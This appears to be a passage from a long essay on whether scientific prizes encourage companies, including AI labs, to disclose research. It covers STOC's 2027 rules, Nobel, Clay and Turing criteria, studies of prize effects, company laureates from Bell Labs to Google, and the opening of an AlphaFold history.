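AI has created another problem for conferences by letting authors produce more papers than reviewers can read. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Every submission is public from the start, names its authors, and must include a video of one of them explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

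These rules change what an author must do to earn credit. A correct proof used to be good evidence that its authors understood it, but they must now demonstrate that understanding separately in a video. Public submission also lets rivals read a paper months before the committee decides on it, and everyone can see which papers it rejected. This should discourage weak submissions, and it gives authors a dated public claim to priority.

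STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as either of the two previous meetings received. Early disclosure did not drive authors away, though AI probably contributed more to the increase than the rules did. The cap limits how many papers each author can submit but not how many authors can submit, so the committee still had about twice as many papers to judge.

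## What scientific prizes require and reward

STOC's committee can change its rules each year and soon see how authors respond. Prize committees have less control because they mostly judge work finished long ago. A prize can still encourage openness if researchers hope to win it and expect the committee to pass over work it cannot read. The size of this effect depends on what the rules require, when the reward comes and who receives it.

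### Prizes and patents

A scientist starting a project cannot know whether it will qualify for a recognition prize, such as a Nobel or the Turing Award, the most prestigious award in computer science. An inducement prize gives researchers a clear target from the start. For example, in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous mathematics problems, the Millennium Prize Problems.

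Patents also reward disclosure, but on stricter terms. The published description has to let a specialist make and use the invention, and the owner's exclusive rights usually end 20 years after the application. The examiner checks that the invention is new, useful and not obvious, but does not have to find it important.

A company has more reason to disclose a discovery to get a patent than to win a prize. The company normally owns the patent, which makes up for the lost trade secret, whereas prize money goes to the researcher and the company gets only some of the reputation. Prizes are better for everyone else, because they give nobody the right to restrict how the discovery is used. Prizes can also reward work that cannot be patented, such as mathematical theorems. A mathematician who proves a theorem has little to gain from it beyond credit, a better job and perhaps a prize.

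The sponsor of an inducement prize can make openness a condition of payment. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations, and required the winning team to license its method to Netflix and explain publicly how it worked. In 2023, the trading firm XTX Markets went further, offering $5 million for the first AI model to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, on condition that the developers share the model publicly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, but with models they had not released, which left them ineligible. For companies of their size, $5 million was too little to justify giving away a leading model.

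### How far the Nobel rules reach

Under Section 3 of the Nobel Foundation's statutes, "a written work" can win a Nobel Prize only if it has been published. Publication can take forms other than print, and each awarding body decides which of those forms count. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences is the awarding body for physics and chemistry.

The word "written" seems to narrow the rule considerably. Elsewhere in the statutes, "a work" means any achievement that might win. A novel is a written work, but a discovery in physics is not, even though physicists normally report their discoveries in writing. Alfred Nobel's will also allows the physics prize to go to an invention and the chemistry prize to an improvement, either of which an engineer could make without writing a paper.

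"Written work" could also be read more broadly to mean the paper that reports the discovery. Even then, Section 3 would require only that the paper be public. It sets no standard for how much the paper must reveal, and it does not mention peer review, code, data or trained models. A company's technical report that left out the method could satisfy this requirement if the Academy accepted such reports as a form of publication.

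The remaining sections add little. Under Section 8, nominators should send the publications "and other documents" that support their case, but they don't have to make those documents public. Under the Nobel Foundation's *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences*, a nomination in physics or chemistry should include "evidence in support", with no mention of publications. Under Section 5, the awarding body must find a work outstandingly important by "experience or expert scrutiny", and years of experience with a useful product could show its importance without showing how it works. Section 9 obliges winners, whenever possible, to give a lecture on a subject relevant to the work within six months of the ceremony, but they choose what to include.

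So the Academy could probably honour a partly secret discovery without breaking its rules. But it has practical reasons not to. Its experts would find it hard to vouch for a method they could not examine, and nobody can appeal against its awards.

The rules on who can win are much firmer. Under Section 4, no more than three people can share a prize, and a scientist who died before the decision cannot win. The awarding bodies may honour institutions, but in the sciences they have only ever chosen individuals. The three-person limit was not always so explicit. According to an early handbook, *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, a prize for joint work went to "all participants in common", however many there were.

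### The Millennium Prizes and the Turing Award

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, last revised in 2018, requires a complete solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, with named editors and a process for having experts verify the paper. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. Clay judges acceptance partly by what independent researchers write about the proof and how often it is discussed at conferences. If Clay then thinks the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area.

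The Clay Mathematics Institute does not accept direct submissions for its Millennium Prizes or consider supplementary material from the author, so the published paper has to convince mathematicians on its own. This makes the Millennium Prizes the strictest of the major prizes about disclosure, partly because a full published proof gives readers everything they need to check it. Readers also need the data to check a biology paper, and they need the data, the code and a large amount of computing power to check a paper on a language model.

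Clay can relax its journal conditions if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. It might want to do so for work like Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only solution for which it had awarded a Millennium Prize by the end of 2025. Perelman posted the proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians published detailed accounts of it, and Clay offered him the prize in 2010. He declined, saying that Richard Hamilton, whose method he had built on, had contributed no less than he had.

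The Clay rules do not cover how a mathematician found the proof. This mattered little when proofs came from years of human thought, but AI developers can now publish a full proof while keeping the system that produced it private. After OpenAI solved one of Clay's seven problems with an internal model, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) described keeping such systems private as a major problem for open science. Clay could still award a prize for such a proof, though The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI has said it will not claim one.

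Clay has kept its standard for proofs. A computer can now check a formal version of a proof line by line, which might seem to make a two-year wait unnecessary. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) acknowledges that the institute's rules predate the current power of such checking, but maintains that their principles still hold. Clay wants both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". A computer can establish correctness without any mathematician understanding the argument, so to satisfy Clay, a company has to help people understand its proof or wait for others to explain it.

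The Turing Award's criteria concern influence rather than publication. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, gives the award for technical contributions "of lasting and major technical importance" to computing (ACM, 2024). Google funds the $1 million prize. A notice from the University of Guelph adds that a nomination should rest on one outstanding, trend-setting technical achievement and include letters from prominent people who represent the field broadly and can show the work's lasting impact. The notice also recommends a nominator from outside the candidate's organisation.

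These criteria favour open work indirectly. Researchers elsewhere can hardly follow a trend they cannot see, and few outsiders could write informed letters about a method known only inside one company. But a closed product can also change a field. Thousands of researchers used GPT-4 and could honestly describe its impact without knowing how OpenAI had built it.

| Reward | What must be public | Are code, data or models required? | When the reward comes |
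|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize in physics or chemistry | Any "written work" under consideration | No | Once the Academy is sure of the work's importance |
| Millennium Prize | A complete solution in a refereed publication | No, and Clay ignores supplements from authors | At least two years after publication |
| Turing Award | Nothing specified | No | Once the work's impact looks lasting |
| Patent | A description that lets a specialist make and use the invention | Only if the description would be inadequate without them | When the patent office grants it |

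### The argument that prizes promote openness

The argument that prizes encourage openness assumes that researchers want them enough to let them influence their decisions. A committee can honour only work that it knows about and can judge, and it usually relies on publications. A researcher who hopes to win must therefore publish, which may require persuading an employer to allow it. If the publication is detailed enough for others to check and reuse the work, the hope of a prize will have made the research more open.

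Committees probably choose mostly published work, whatever their rules allow. But publication alone does not make research reusable, and only Clay requires anything close to a full account. It is harder to assess whether researchers want prizes enough to change their behaviour. Scientists value a Nobel Prize, but it usually comes too late, and to too few people, to do much for openness.

A distant prize is worth little to someone deciding whether to publish today. Suppose a researcher values the money and fame of a Nobel Prize at $10 million and has a 1% chance of winning one in 20 years, which is more than almost anyone has. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that chance is worth about $38,000 now. The researchers in the hypothetical company described earlier gave up about four times as much every year to be able to publish.

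Scientists often wait more than 20 years for a Nobel Prize. Santo Fortunato and colleagues calculated in 2014 that about 60% of physics prizes since 1985 had come more than 20 years after the discovery, compared with 11% before 1940. Peter Higgs predicted a new particle in 1964 and won in 2013, after physicists had detected it. Nobel's will called for prizes for work done "during the preceding year", but Section 2 of the statutes allows a committee to honour older work if its significance has only recently become apparent. Some scientists win quickly, such as the two IBM researchers who discovered high-temperature superconductors and won a year after publishing.

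Delaying a prize also benefits openness, because the committee can see whether other laboratories have reproduced the result and built on it, and laboratories can do both more easily if they have the details. A quicker prize would give researchers more incentive to publish, but the committee would have less evidence that the work was good.

The Nobel Prize's three-person limit weakens the incentive for most members of a large team. If 200 people build an AI system, at least 197 of them will not share a Nobel Prize for it. The leaders have a better chance, and they also have more influence over whether the company publishes, so the limit does less damage than one would expect from the number of people it excludes. It also gives the leaders a reason to want a conventional paper that makes their own part clear. The GPT-4 report credits the company as a whole, so a prize committee would have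 to guess whom to honour. Jin and Uzzi (2021), writing for the American Physical Society, mention discussion of team prizes, which would spread the reward more widely. The Clay Mathematics Institute already sets no limit on how many people may share a Millennium Prize.

### Finished results and shared steps

Prizes for complete solutions can also discourage researchers from sharing their progress. In the two-stage race described earlier, the leading team did better by hiding the first step if the prize for the final step was large enough. Clay's rules could create this problem because they require a complete solution and exclude papers on closely related questions.

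The Clay rules also contain a partial remedy. Clay pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier. It may mention that work when it announces the prize, or include its author among the winners. Publishing an important step therefore gives a mathematician a chance at a share of the prize that keeping it private would not.

In the two-stage race, suppose the prize is worth 20 units of credit, as before, and the sponsor always gives part of it to whoever first published the first step. Publishing that step becomes the better choice again once the share exceeds one sixth, except for a team that knows it is ahead of a secretive rival, which does better by staying silent whatever the share. But Clay doesn't guarantee a share. Its rules say only that it "may" recognise earlier work, so a cautious team would probably expect less than a sixth.

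Clay's rule covers only published insights. A mathematician who privately explains a crucial idea to colleagues has no claim under it if they then finish the proof. This encourages people to post their ideas publicly with a date, but it may also make them more careful about what they share in conversation.

### What committees never see

Committees judge the work that researchers show them, so they cannot take account of what a company held back. If two researchers have each published one brilliant paper, those papers compete on equal terms under all three sets of rules, even if one researcher has also published everything else she found and the other's employer has kept ten further discoveries secret. A company can therefore win the same honours by releasing only a few celebrated results as by releasing everything.

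Prize committees' own secrecy makes it harder for them to discourage secretive research. Nobel deliberations stay closed for at least 50 years, and the Academy normally protects material about a scientist's research for the scientist's lifetime. Clay also keeps its deliberations private for 50 years unless its governing bodies agree to release them, and it does not explain its decisions to people whose proofs it has evaluated. If a committee passed over a candidate because the work was too secretive, nobody outside would find out, so the decision would give companies no reason to be more open.

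There are good reasons for confidentiality, since experts give franker opinions in private and losing candidates avoid embarrassment. A committee could keep it and still publish general criteria. The Academy might announce, for example, that it will consider a computational discovery only if other scientists can run the program behind it. Such a rule would influence companies long before anyone won a prize under it.

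### What changes after a prize

Merton argued in 1968 that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for the same contribution. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. Prizes can start this process by turning a small difference in merit into a large difference in status. Merton's example was the French Academy, which has 40 seats, so whoever deserved a 41st remained an outsider despite being perhaps nearly as good as the members.

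The effect is difficult to measure because famous scientists may simply write better papers. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) compares scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute between 1984 and 2003 with others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The institute is an American foundation that appoints leading biomedical scientists, and an appointment brings great prestige and a large research budget.

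In a simple comparison, papers the investigators published after the honour received about 10 more citations each than those of similar scientists, a gain of 12%. More than a third of that advantage disappeared when Azoulay and colleagues compared only papers in the same journal. The investigators' larger budgets could also have improved their later work.

Azoulay and colleagues therefore studied papers the investigators had published before their appointments, since the money could not have improved those papers. They paired 3,636 of them with papers by the other scientists from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and nearly identical citation records up to the appointment. Any later gap in citations would probably be due to the change in status.

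Papers published two or more years before an appointment generally saw no noticeable increase in citations. Papers from the year immediately before it received 24 extra citations over the next ten years, while the comparison papers averaged 68 in total. The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and it was also larger for papers on novel subjects and for scientists who had been less eminent before the appointment. Readers seem to rely on the author's status when they cannot easily judge the work.

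That finding may matter for AI companies, because an unreviewed technical report that omits the method is much harder to judge than a paper in a biology journal. If AI researchers respond to status as the biologists did, a famous laboratory's name will help it most when it gives readers the least information for judging its work. A prize for one of its scientists could then bring extra credit to its closed work as well as its open work. This is an extrapolation, since the study covered only academic scientists and excluded the 16 investigators who had left academia.

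Prizes are also associated with growth in the topics they honour. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, linked 405 prizes to 11,539 research topics on which winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown similarly over the ten years before the prize. Ten years after the prize, the honoured topics were producing 40% more papers a year than the matched ones, receiving 33% more citations and attracting 37% more newcomers.

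Jin and colleagues do not claim that the prizes caused this growth. Committees may be good at picking topics that are about to grow quickly, and matching topics by past growth cannot rule that out. Among topics supported by the US National Institutes of Health, research funding did not explain the difference in growth. The association was stronger for prizes that honoured recent work, which fits the complaint that late prizes have less influence.

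If the prizes did cause some of the growth, more people would use what the winners disclosed, making each disclosure more valuable to science. But the newcomers would also be competitors, and Hill and Stein found that structural biologists rushed their work where competition was fiercest. A company might respond to a crowded field by publishing less about it.

A prize can also change how much the winner publishes. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2015) compared winners of the Fields Medal with similarly accomplished mathematicians who had won other major prizes but not the medal. The International Mathematical Union awards the medal every four years to mathematicians under 40. The two groups published at about the same rate until the year of the award, after which the medallists' output fell behind, partly because they began to explore unfamiliar subjects, which takes time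 and yields fewer papers.

The decline fits the idea that mathematicians work partly for prizes and ease off once they have won. It also fits the idea that winning gives them the security to try something difficult. Neither explanation implies that medallists started hiding results, because they may have had fewer finished results to publish.

None of these studies measures whether prizes make companies disclose more. To find out, researchers could compare what companies publish on topics that recently won a prize with what they publish on similar topics that have won nothing. They would also need to know how many papers companies blocked from publication, which only the companies could tell them.

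## Company researchers who won top prizes

Company scientists have won enough Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards that we can see how their employers handled publication. Most of the employers published for commercial reasons, usually after applying for a patent. Several famous laureates associated with companies did their prize-winning work at universities.

### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly. Clinton Davisson won the lab's first Nobel Prize, the 1937 physics prize, for showing that electrons can behave like waves. He studied how metals emit and scatter electrons, which mattered to AT&T because it used vacuum tubes to amplify long-distance calls. In January 1927 he and Lester Germer saw electrons bounce off a nickel crystal in the pattern that waves would make, and they announced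 it in *Nature* that April. Bell had little reason to hold the paper back, since the finding gave a competitor nothing to sell. A delay could also have lost Davisson priority, because George Paget Thomson of the University of Aberdeen reported similar evidence in June. Thomson shared the prize with him.

The transistor, a device that amplifies or switches electric current, had obvious commercial value, and Bell handled it more cautiously. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first working one in December 1947. Bell filed a patent application in February 1948 and a fuller one on 17 June. Eight days later the *Physical Review* received Bardeen and Brattain's letter describing the device, and Bell announced the invention to the press on 30 June. The gap between invention and announcement was about as long as the embargo Google DeepMind put on strategic papers in 2025. But Bell used the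 time to apply for patents, so it could publish and still charge other companies for making transistors.

William Shockley, who led the group, thought of a better transistor design in January 1948 and kept it from his colleagues Bardeen and Brattain for nearly a month, apparently because he wanted an invention of his own. All three shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics.

Bell shared its manufacturing knowledge less freely than its physics. In 1952 it taught about 40 companies how to make transistors, for a fee of $25,000 each. The US government had sued AT&T for monopoly practices in 1949, which gave the company another reason to share the technology. Under the 1956 settlement, AT&T had to license its existing patents without royalties.

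By 2009, 13 Bell Labs scientists had shared seven Nobel Prizes, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science* (2009). The latest two had done their work 40 years earlier. Marc Brodsky, a former head of the American Institute of Physics, explained that a monopoly could invest in long-term research knowing it would eventually benefit. Telephone customers paid for the laboratory through their bills, and AT&T had no strong rival that could use a published discovery to take those customers away. Among other reasons, Michael Lubell of the American Physical Society cited America's dominance in research money and talent at the time.

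AT&T's monopoly ended with its break-up, agreed in 1982, and other companies also cut back their basic research in the 1980s. Private industry's share of basic research articles in physics fell from about 10% in 1988 to less than 3% by 2005.

### Patent first, paper later

Most companies have no monopoly, but a patent can give them some of the same protection. Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian biotechnology company Cetus, thought of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) in 1983. PCR copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times, which makes tiny samples large enough to study. Cetus applied for a patent in March 1985, and the first paper appeared in *Science* that December.

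That paper was about using PCR to diagnose sickle cell disease, and Mullis was the fourth of its seven authors. He had meant to publish the method itself first but was slow to write it up. *Nature* and *Science* both rejected his own paper, which came out in 1987 in a specialist series. Someone who had read only the journal papers could easily have given most of the credit to his colleagues, but the basic patent named Mullis as its sole inventor. He shared the 1993 chemistry prize with Michael Smith, who won for a different method, and no one else from Cetus won a share.

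Cetus paid Mullis a $10,000 bonus and sold the rights to PCR for $300 million in 1991. The company had lost little by letting its scientists publish, because laboratories that read the papers became potential customers for a technique it owned.

Koichi Tanaka's case is harder to explain if scientists win prizes by publishing a lot. Tanaka was an engineer with a bachelor's degree at Shimadzu, a Japanese maker of scientific instruments. In February 1985 he found a way to give large protein molecules an electric charge without breaking them, so that an instrument could weigh them. He had mixed two materials by mistake and decided to test the mixture anyway. Shimadzu applied for a Japanese patent that August. Tanaka presented the work at meetings in Japan in 1987 and published a short paper in English in 1988.

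The German scientists Franz Hillenkamp and Michael Karas published a related method later in 1988, and laboratories went on to use theirs. Many specialists were surprised when Tanaka shared the 2002 chemistry prize and Hillenkamp and Karas did not. The prize already had three winners, the most the rules allow. The Academy rewarded Tanaka for being first, and a few talks and one short paper were enough to establish that. Shimadzu's openness made commercial sense because it wanted to sell the instrument, though it sold only one of the original model. It paid Tanaka about 11,000 yen for the patent, less than $100.

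The research behind the 2025 medicine prize was kept quiet for longer. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell shared the prize with Shimon Sakaguchi of Osaka University for discoveries about the cells that stop the immune system from attacking the body. Brunkow and Ramsdell had worked at Darwin Molecular, a small company near Seattle that looked for drug targets, according to the slides for Brunkow's Nobel lecture (Brunkow, 2026). They studied "scurfy" mice, a strain whose males die young because their immune systems run out of control, and traced the disease to a fault in a gene now called FOXP3.

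Brunkow began the work in 1995 and published it in 2001, according to the Institute for Systems Biology, where she now works (ISB, 2025). The company had announced the discovery some years earlier. After the British firm Chiroscience bought most of Darwin in 1996, Lisa Seachrist reported in the trade newspaper BioWorld that the company had isolated the gene and filed for patents. Ramsdell told her that it had worked out what the gene did but would keep that information proprietary while it studied the biological pathway. The company thus claimed the discovery while withholding what rivals most needed, as Galileo had done with his anagram.

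The company eventually published three papers in *Nature Genetics* connecting the mouse gene to a rare human disease. Rachel Tompa, writing for ISB, says the team did this work with researchers at two universities. Those partners may have made it harder to keep the work secret, since academics need to publish. In GeekWire's *How a scrappy biotech backed by Microsoft's co-founders set the stage* (2025), Brunkow remembered having "the freedom to try different things".

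The company seems to have earned little from either the secrecy or the patents. A Canadian patent application by Brunkow, Jeffery and colleagues lapsed, the Seattle-area laboratory closed in 2004, and no treatment aimed at these cells had reached the market by the time of the prize.

| Winners and employer | Discovery | First patent application | First paper | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bardeen and Brattain, Bell Labs | December 1947 | February 1948 | July 1948 | 1956 |
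| Mullis, Cetus | 1983 | March 1985 | December 1985 | 1993 |
| Tanaka, Shimadzu | February 1985 | August 1985 | 1988 | 2002 |
| Brunkow and Ramsdell, Chiroscience | 1996–99 | By 1999 | 2001 | 2025 |

In all four cases the company applied for a patent before its scientists published a paper. AI companies can do the same, as Google did with the Transformer, but a patent does little to protect a training method. A patent owner can inspect a rival's transistor, or find out which gene a rival's drug acts on, but cannot see how a rival trained its model. An AI company therefore gives up more by publishing than Bell or Cetus did.

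### Prizes for work done elsewhere

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, which trains networks of many layers of simple artificial neurons. When ACM announced the award in March 2019, Hinton worked part-time for Google and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook. These jobs alone do not show that the companies produced the prize-winning work.

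Hinton did almost all of his prize-winning work at universities. In 1986 he and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors. In 2012 he and two students at the University of Toronto published an image-recognition system that beat its competitors by a wide margin. A few months later, Google paid $44 million for the tiny company the three had formed. His openly published research had made him valuable to Google before the company had any say in what he published.

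Google also let Hinton publish while he worked there. In 2015 he and two colleagues described distillation, a way of training a small network to imitate a larger one. Their paper built on earlier work at Cornell University and had more than 14,000 citations by 2023, but neither of his prizes was for it.

LeCun did much of his prize-winning work at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, long before he joined Facebook. He arrived in 1988 and developed convolutional networks, which recognise images by applying the same small filters to every part of a picture. In 1989 his team published a version that read handwritten postcodes, and AT&T applied for a patent. AT&T later owned NCR, whose machines used the networks to read cheques, so it could earn money from the idea even though it was published.

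Hinton won again in 2024, sharing the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for discoveries in the early 1980s that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Hopfield had shown how a network could store patterns and recover them from incomplete versions. Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon University, had helped develop the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns the typical features of its examples. Hopfield's 1982 paper listed both the California Institute of Technology and Bell Labs as his addresses, so Bell has a better claim to the prize than other companies do.

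The table separates the place where each winner did the main prize-winning work from the technology company that employed him later.

| Winner | Prize | Main place of the work | Later employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Turing 2018, Nobel 2024 | Carnegie Mellon and Toronto | Google, 2013–23 |
| LeCun | Turing 2018 | Bell Labs | Facebook (now Meta), from 2013 |
| Bengio | Turing 2018 | University of Montreal | None; he stayed in Montreal |
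| Hopfield | Nobel 2024 | Caltech and Bell Labs | None; he went to Princeton |
| Devoret and Martinis | Nobel 2025 | University of California, Berkeley | Google |

### The 2024 argument over Google

The day after Hinton won his Nobel Prize, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind won a share of the chemistry prize for predicting the shapes of proteins. Three of the week's winners had ties to Google, and the awards started an argument about the company's power over research.

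In Coulter's Reuters article *Google's Nobel prize winners stir debate over AI research*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall said that the lack of a Nobel Prize for mathematics or computing had distorted the outcome, and that the committee had been "very creative" in honouring Hinton through physics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Hinton's work was physics and called for more public investment in research. Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment* reported that researchers worried the huge resources AI needs could concentrate control of it in profit-seeking companies.

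Hinton's prize is weak evidence for that worry. He did the work before Google existed, with little computing power, and credited "basic, curiosity-driven research" in an Associated Press report that The Star published as *AI is having its Nobel moment*. Hassabis and Jumper's prize is stronger evidence, because they did their work inside the company with its computers. Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that very few companies had enough computing power for such discoveries.

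Hassabis said he had modelled DeepMind on Bell Labs and thanked Google for its patience and support. Google's search business paid for DeepMind's research much as telephone bills paid for Davisson's at Bell Labs. The two labs became less alike once OpenAI began competing with Google for the same users, because a method DeepMind published could then help a rival, as few Bell papers could.

### The 2025 and 2026 prizes

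In October 2025, Michel Devoret, Google's chief scientist for quantum hardware, and John Martinis, a former head of that work, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Clarke of Berkeley. Neven (2025), in *Googler Michel Devoret awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics*, counted six Nobel laureates for the company. But the three physicists won for experiments at Berkeley in 1984 and 1985 (Physics Today, *Clarke, Devoret, and Martinis share 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics*, 2025), and Devoret joined Google only in 2024 (Physics World, *John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis win the 2025 Nobel Prize*, 2025). Of the five laureates Google named, only Hassabis and Jumper won for work done at the company.

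A prize announcement can also leave out a company's role. In 2025 Brunkow worked for a non-profit institute, so a count based on current employers would have missed the company where she found the gene.

None of the 2026 science laureates won for company research. The medicine prize went to three professors for a method of controlling nerve cells with light, according to Xinhua's *Trio win Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2026). Francis Halzen of the University of Wisconsin–Madison won the physics prize for work on high-energy neutrinos, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026). The chemistry prize went to Henri Kagan of Université Paris-Sud and Kenso Soai of Tokyo University of Science, according to the Academy's *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026). Of the 15 people who won Nobel Prizes in the sciences over the two years,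 only Brunkow and Ramsdell won for work at a company.

Charles Bennett of IBM shared the 2025 Turing Award, announced in March 2026, with Gilles Brassard of the Université de Montréal for founding the study of quantum information. In 1984 they published a way for two people to agree on a secret key whose safety rests on the laws of physics. The paper threatened no IBM product, and keeping it secret would have meant stopping Brassard, an academic, from publishing. Bennett told IBM (2026) that its laboratory was one of the few places where people could seriously explore such questions. That kind of reputation helps a company recruit.

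IBM counts Bennett as its seventh winner. Two earlier winners had very different experiences with publishing their work. Edgar Codd published his relational model, a way of organising databases as linked tables, in 1970. IBM was slow to turn it into a product, and the company that became Oracle used the published research to reach the market first. John Cocke's team worked from the mid-1970s on a computer with a small set of simple, fast instructions, but IBM published little about it until 1982. By then, university groups at Berkeley and Stanford were developing the same approach. Cocke still won the 1987 award, but IBM's delay left the universities to do much of the public work that spread the idea. David Patterson and John Hennessy, who led the university work, won the 2017 award.

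### How many laureates had ties to industry

Plantec, Le Masson and Weil (2022), in *Nobel laurates and the role of the industry*, examined nearly every laureate in physics, chemistry and medicine to find out who had dealings with industry before making their prize-winning discovery. They checked the authors' affiliations on 84,423 papers and the applicants on 5,207 patent families (groups of applications for one invention).

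About a fifth of top prize winners were company scientists or academics who worked with companies. This share is still rising, mostly because of the academics, while the share of company scientists has been stable since 1970.

The stable share is a little surprising, given how far company research in physics declined. This may be partly because Nobel Prizes often come long after the discovery, and many recent winners made theirs before the laboratories shrank. Growth in company research in biology and medicine may also have made up for some of the loss. The method would miss the industry ties of a professor who advised a company without sharing a paper or a patent with it.

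Laureates with industry ties did not become more secretive after winning, as far as published work can show. Plantec and colleagues found that they went on to publish more than other laureates and that academics used their work more, while industry used it at similar rates. Perhaps companies had sought out these scientists because they were more productive. Pauline Mattsson's research at Lund University suggests another possible explanation in medicine, where laureates often helped commercialise their results but usually stayed in academia and left patents and start-ups to others.

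### Why a list of winners cannot settle the matter

Every company winner described here published something, but this does not show that the hope of a prize encourages companies to be open. It is a selection effect, because committees find candidates largely through published work. Nearly all winners would have published even if prizes influenced no one.

A list of company researchers who won prizes does not show how much the prizes increased disclosure. Suppose companies make 100 discoveries good enough for a prize, publish 20 and keep 80 secret, and a committee honours five of the 20. If companies published all 20 for commercial reasons, the prize caused none of the disclosure. If they published 10 for commercial reasons and the other 10 because their researchers hoped for a prize, it caused half. The list of winners would look the same in both cases.

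To tell these situations apart, one would need to know about the other 80 discoveries or find people whose chance of a prize changed for a reason unrelated to the value of their work. For example, one could check whether mathematicians publish more slowly once they are too old for the Fields Medal. Few of them work for companies, however, and mathematicians have many other reasons to publish.

The 2024 Nobel Prizes are a test closer to AI, because they showed company researchers that computing work could win in physics and chemistry. If this influenced what companies publish, they should since have published more of their AI research in those sciences relative to other subjects. But DeepMind tightened its rules on generative AI papers at about the same time, which could have produced the same pattern by reducing publication on other subjects.

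Another approach is to study discoveries that a company and a university made at about the same time, much as Hill and Stein studied races between laboratories. This avoids comparing projects that differed from the start. *The Effect of Institutional Origin on Inventors' Attention to Science* (Bikard, 2018) used such discoveries to test whether inventors pay less attention to the academic version. *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions* (Bikard, Teodoridis and Vakili, 2018) used simultaneous discoveries to compare academics who worked with companies to those who did not. The same method could show whether a company releases less than a university about the same finding, and how much later. But the data would include only pairs in which both teams published, so discoveries kept secret would still be missing.

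Many companies ask staff to report inventions internally so that lawyers can decide whether to seek a patent. These reports are a better record than public sources because they include work that never becomes public. If a company opened its old reports, historians could count how many important discoveries it kept secret and check whether researchers with a realistic chance of a prize got more of their discoveries released.

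## AlphaFold before and after its Nobel Prize

Companies rarely release their internal records of inventions, but AlphaFold's public history offers some of the same evidence. DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, announced four generations of protein-prediction systems between 2018 and 2026. Three came before DeepMind scientists won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and one after, so outsiders can compare what the companies disclosed each time.

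A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. The second version, AlphaFold 2, first collects the sequences of related proteins. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein. One part of the neural network refines its estimates of which positions lie close together, and another turns those estimates into coordinates for the atoms. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, the archive where structural biologists have to deposit their results.

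### Credit before publication

DeepMind became known in this field through the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public, give entrants only the amino acid sequences, and compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

CASP entrants cannot see the answers, so they cannot fit a program to them, and a high score is good evidence that a method works. A company can therefore get credit for an advance before explaining its method. Galileo's anagram could prove only that he had made a claim by a certain date, while a CASP score also shows that the claim is right.

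The first AlphaFold beat every other team in a 2018 contest to predict protein structures. DeepMind described it in *Nature* in January 2020, about 13 months later. The code it released worked only on the contest proteins, so biologists could not use it on the proteins they were studying.

AlphaFold 2 won by a much wider margin in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported a typical error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of a protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives the contest's overall scores as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington. *DeepMind unveils how it solved a 50-year-old scientific challenge* (Kahn, 2021) recalled that the organisers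 had declared the problem essentially solved by DeepMind.

That gave DeepMind most of the credit for the result on 30 November 2020. DeepMind said the same day that it was preparing a paper for a peer-reviewed journal, but for the next seven and a half months other scientists had little more than a conference presentation to work from.

### What DeepMind released in 2021

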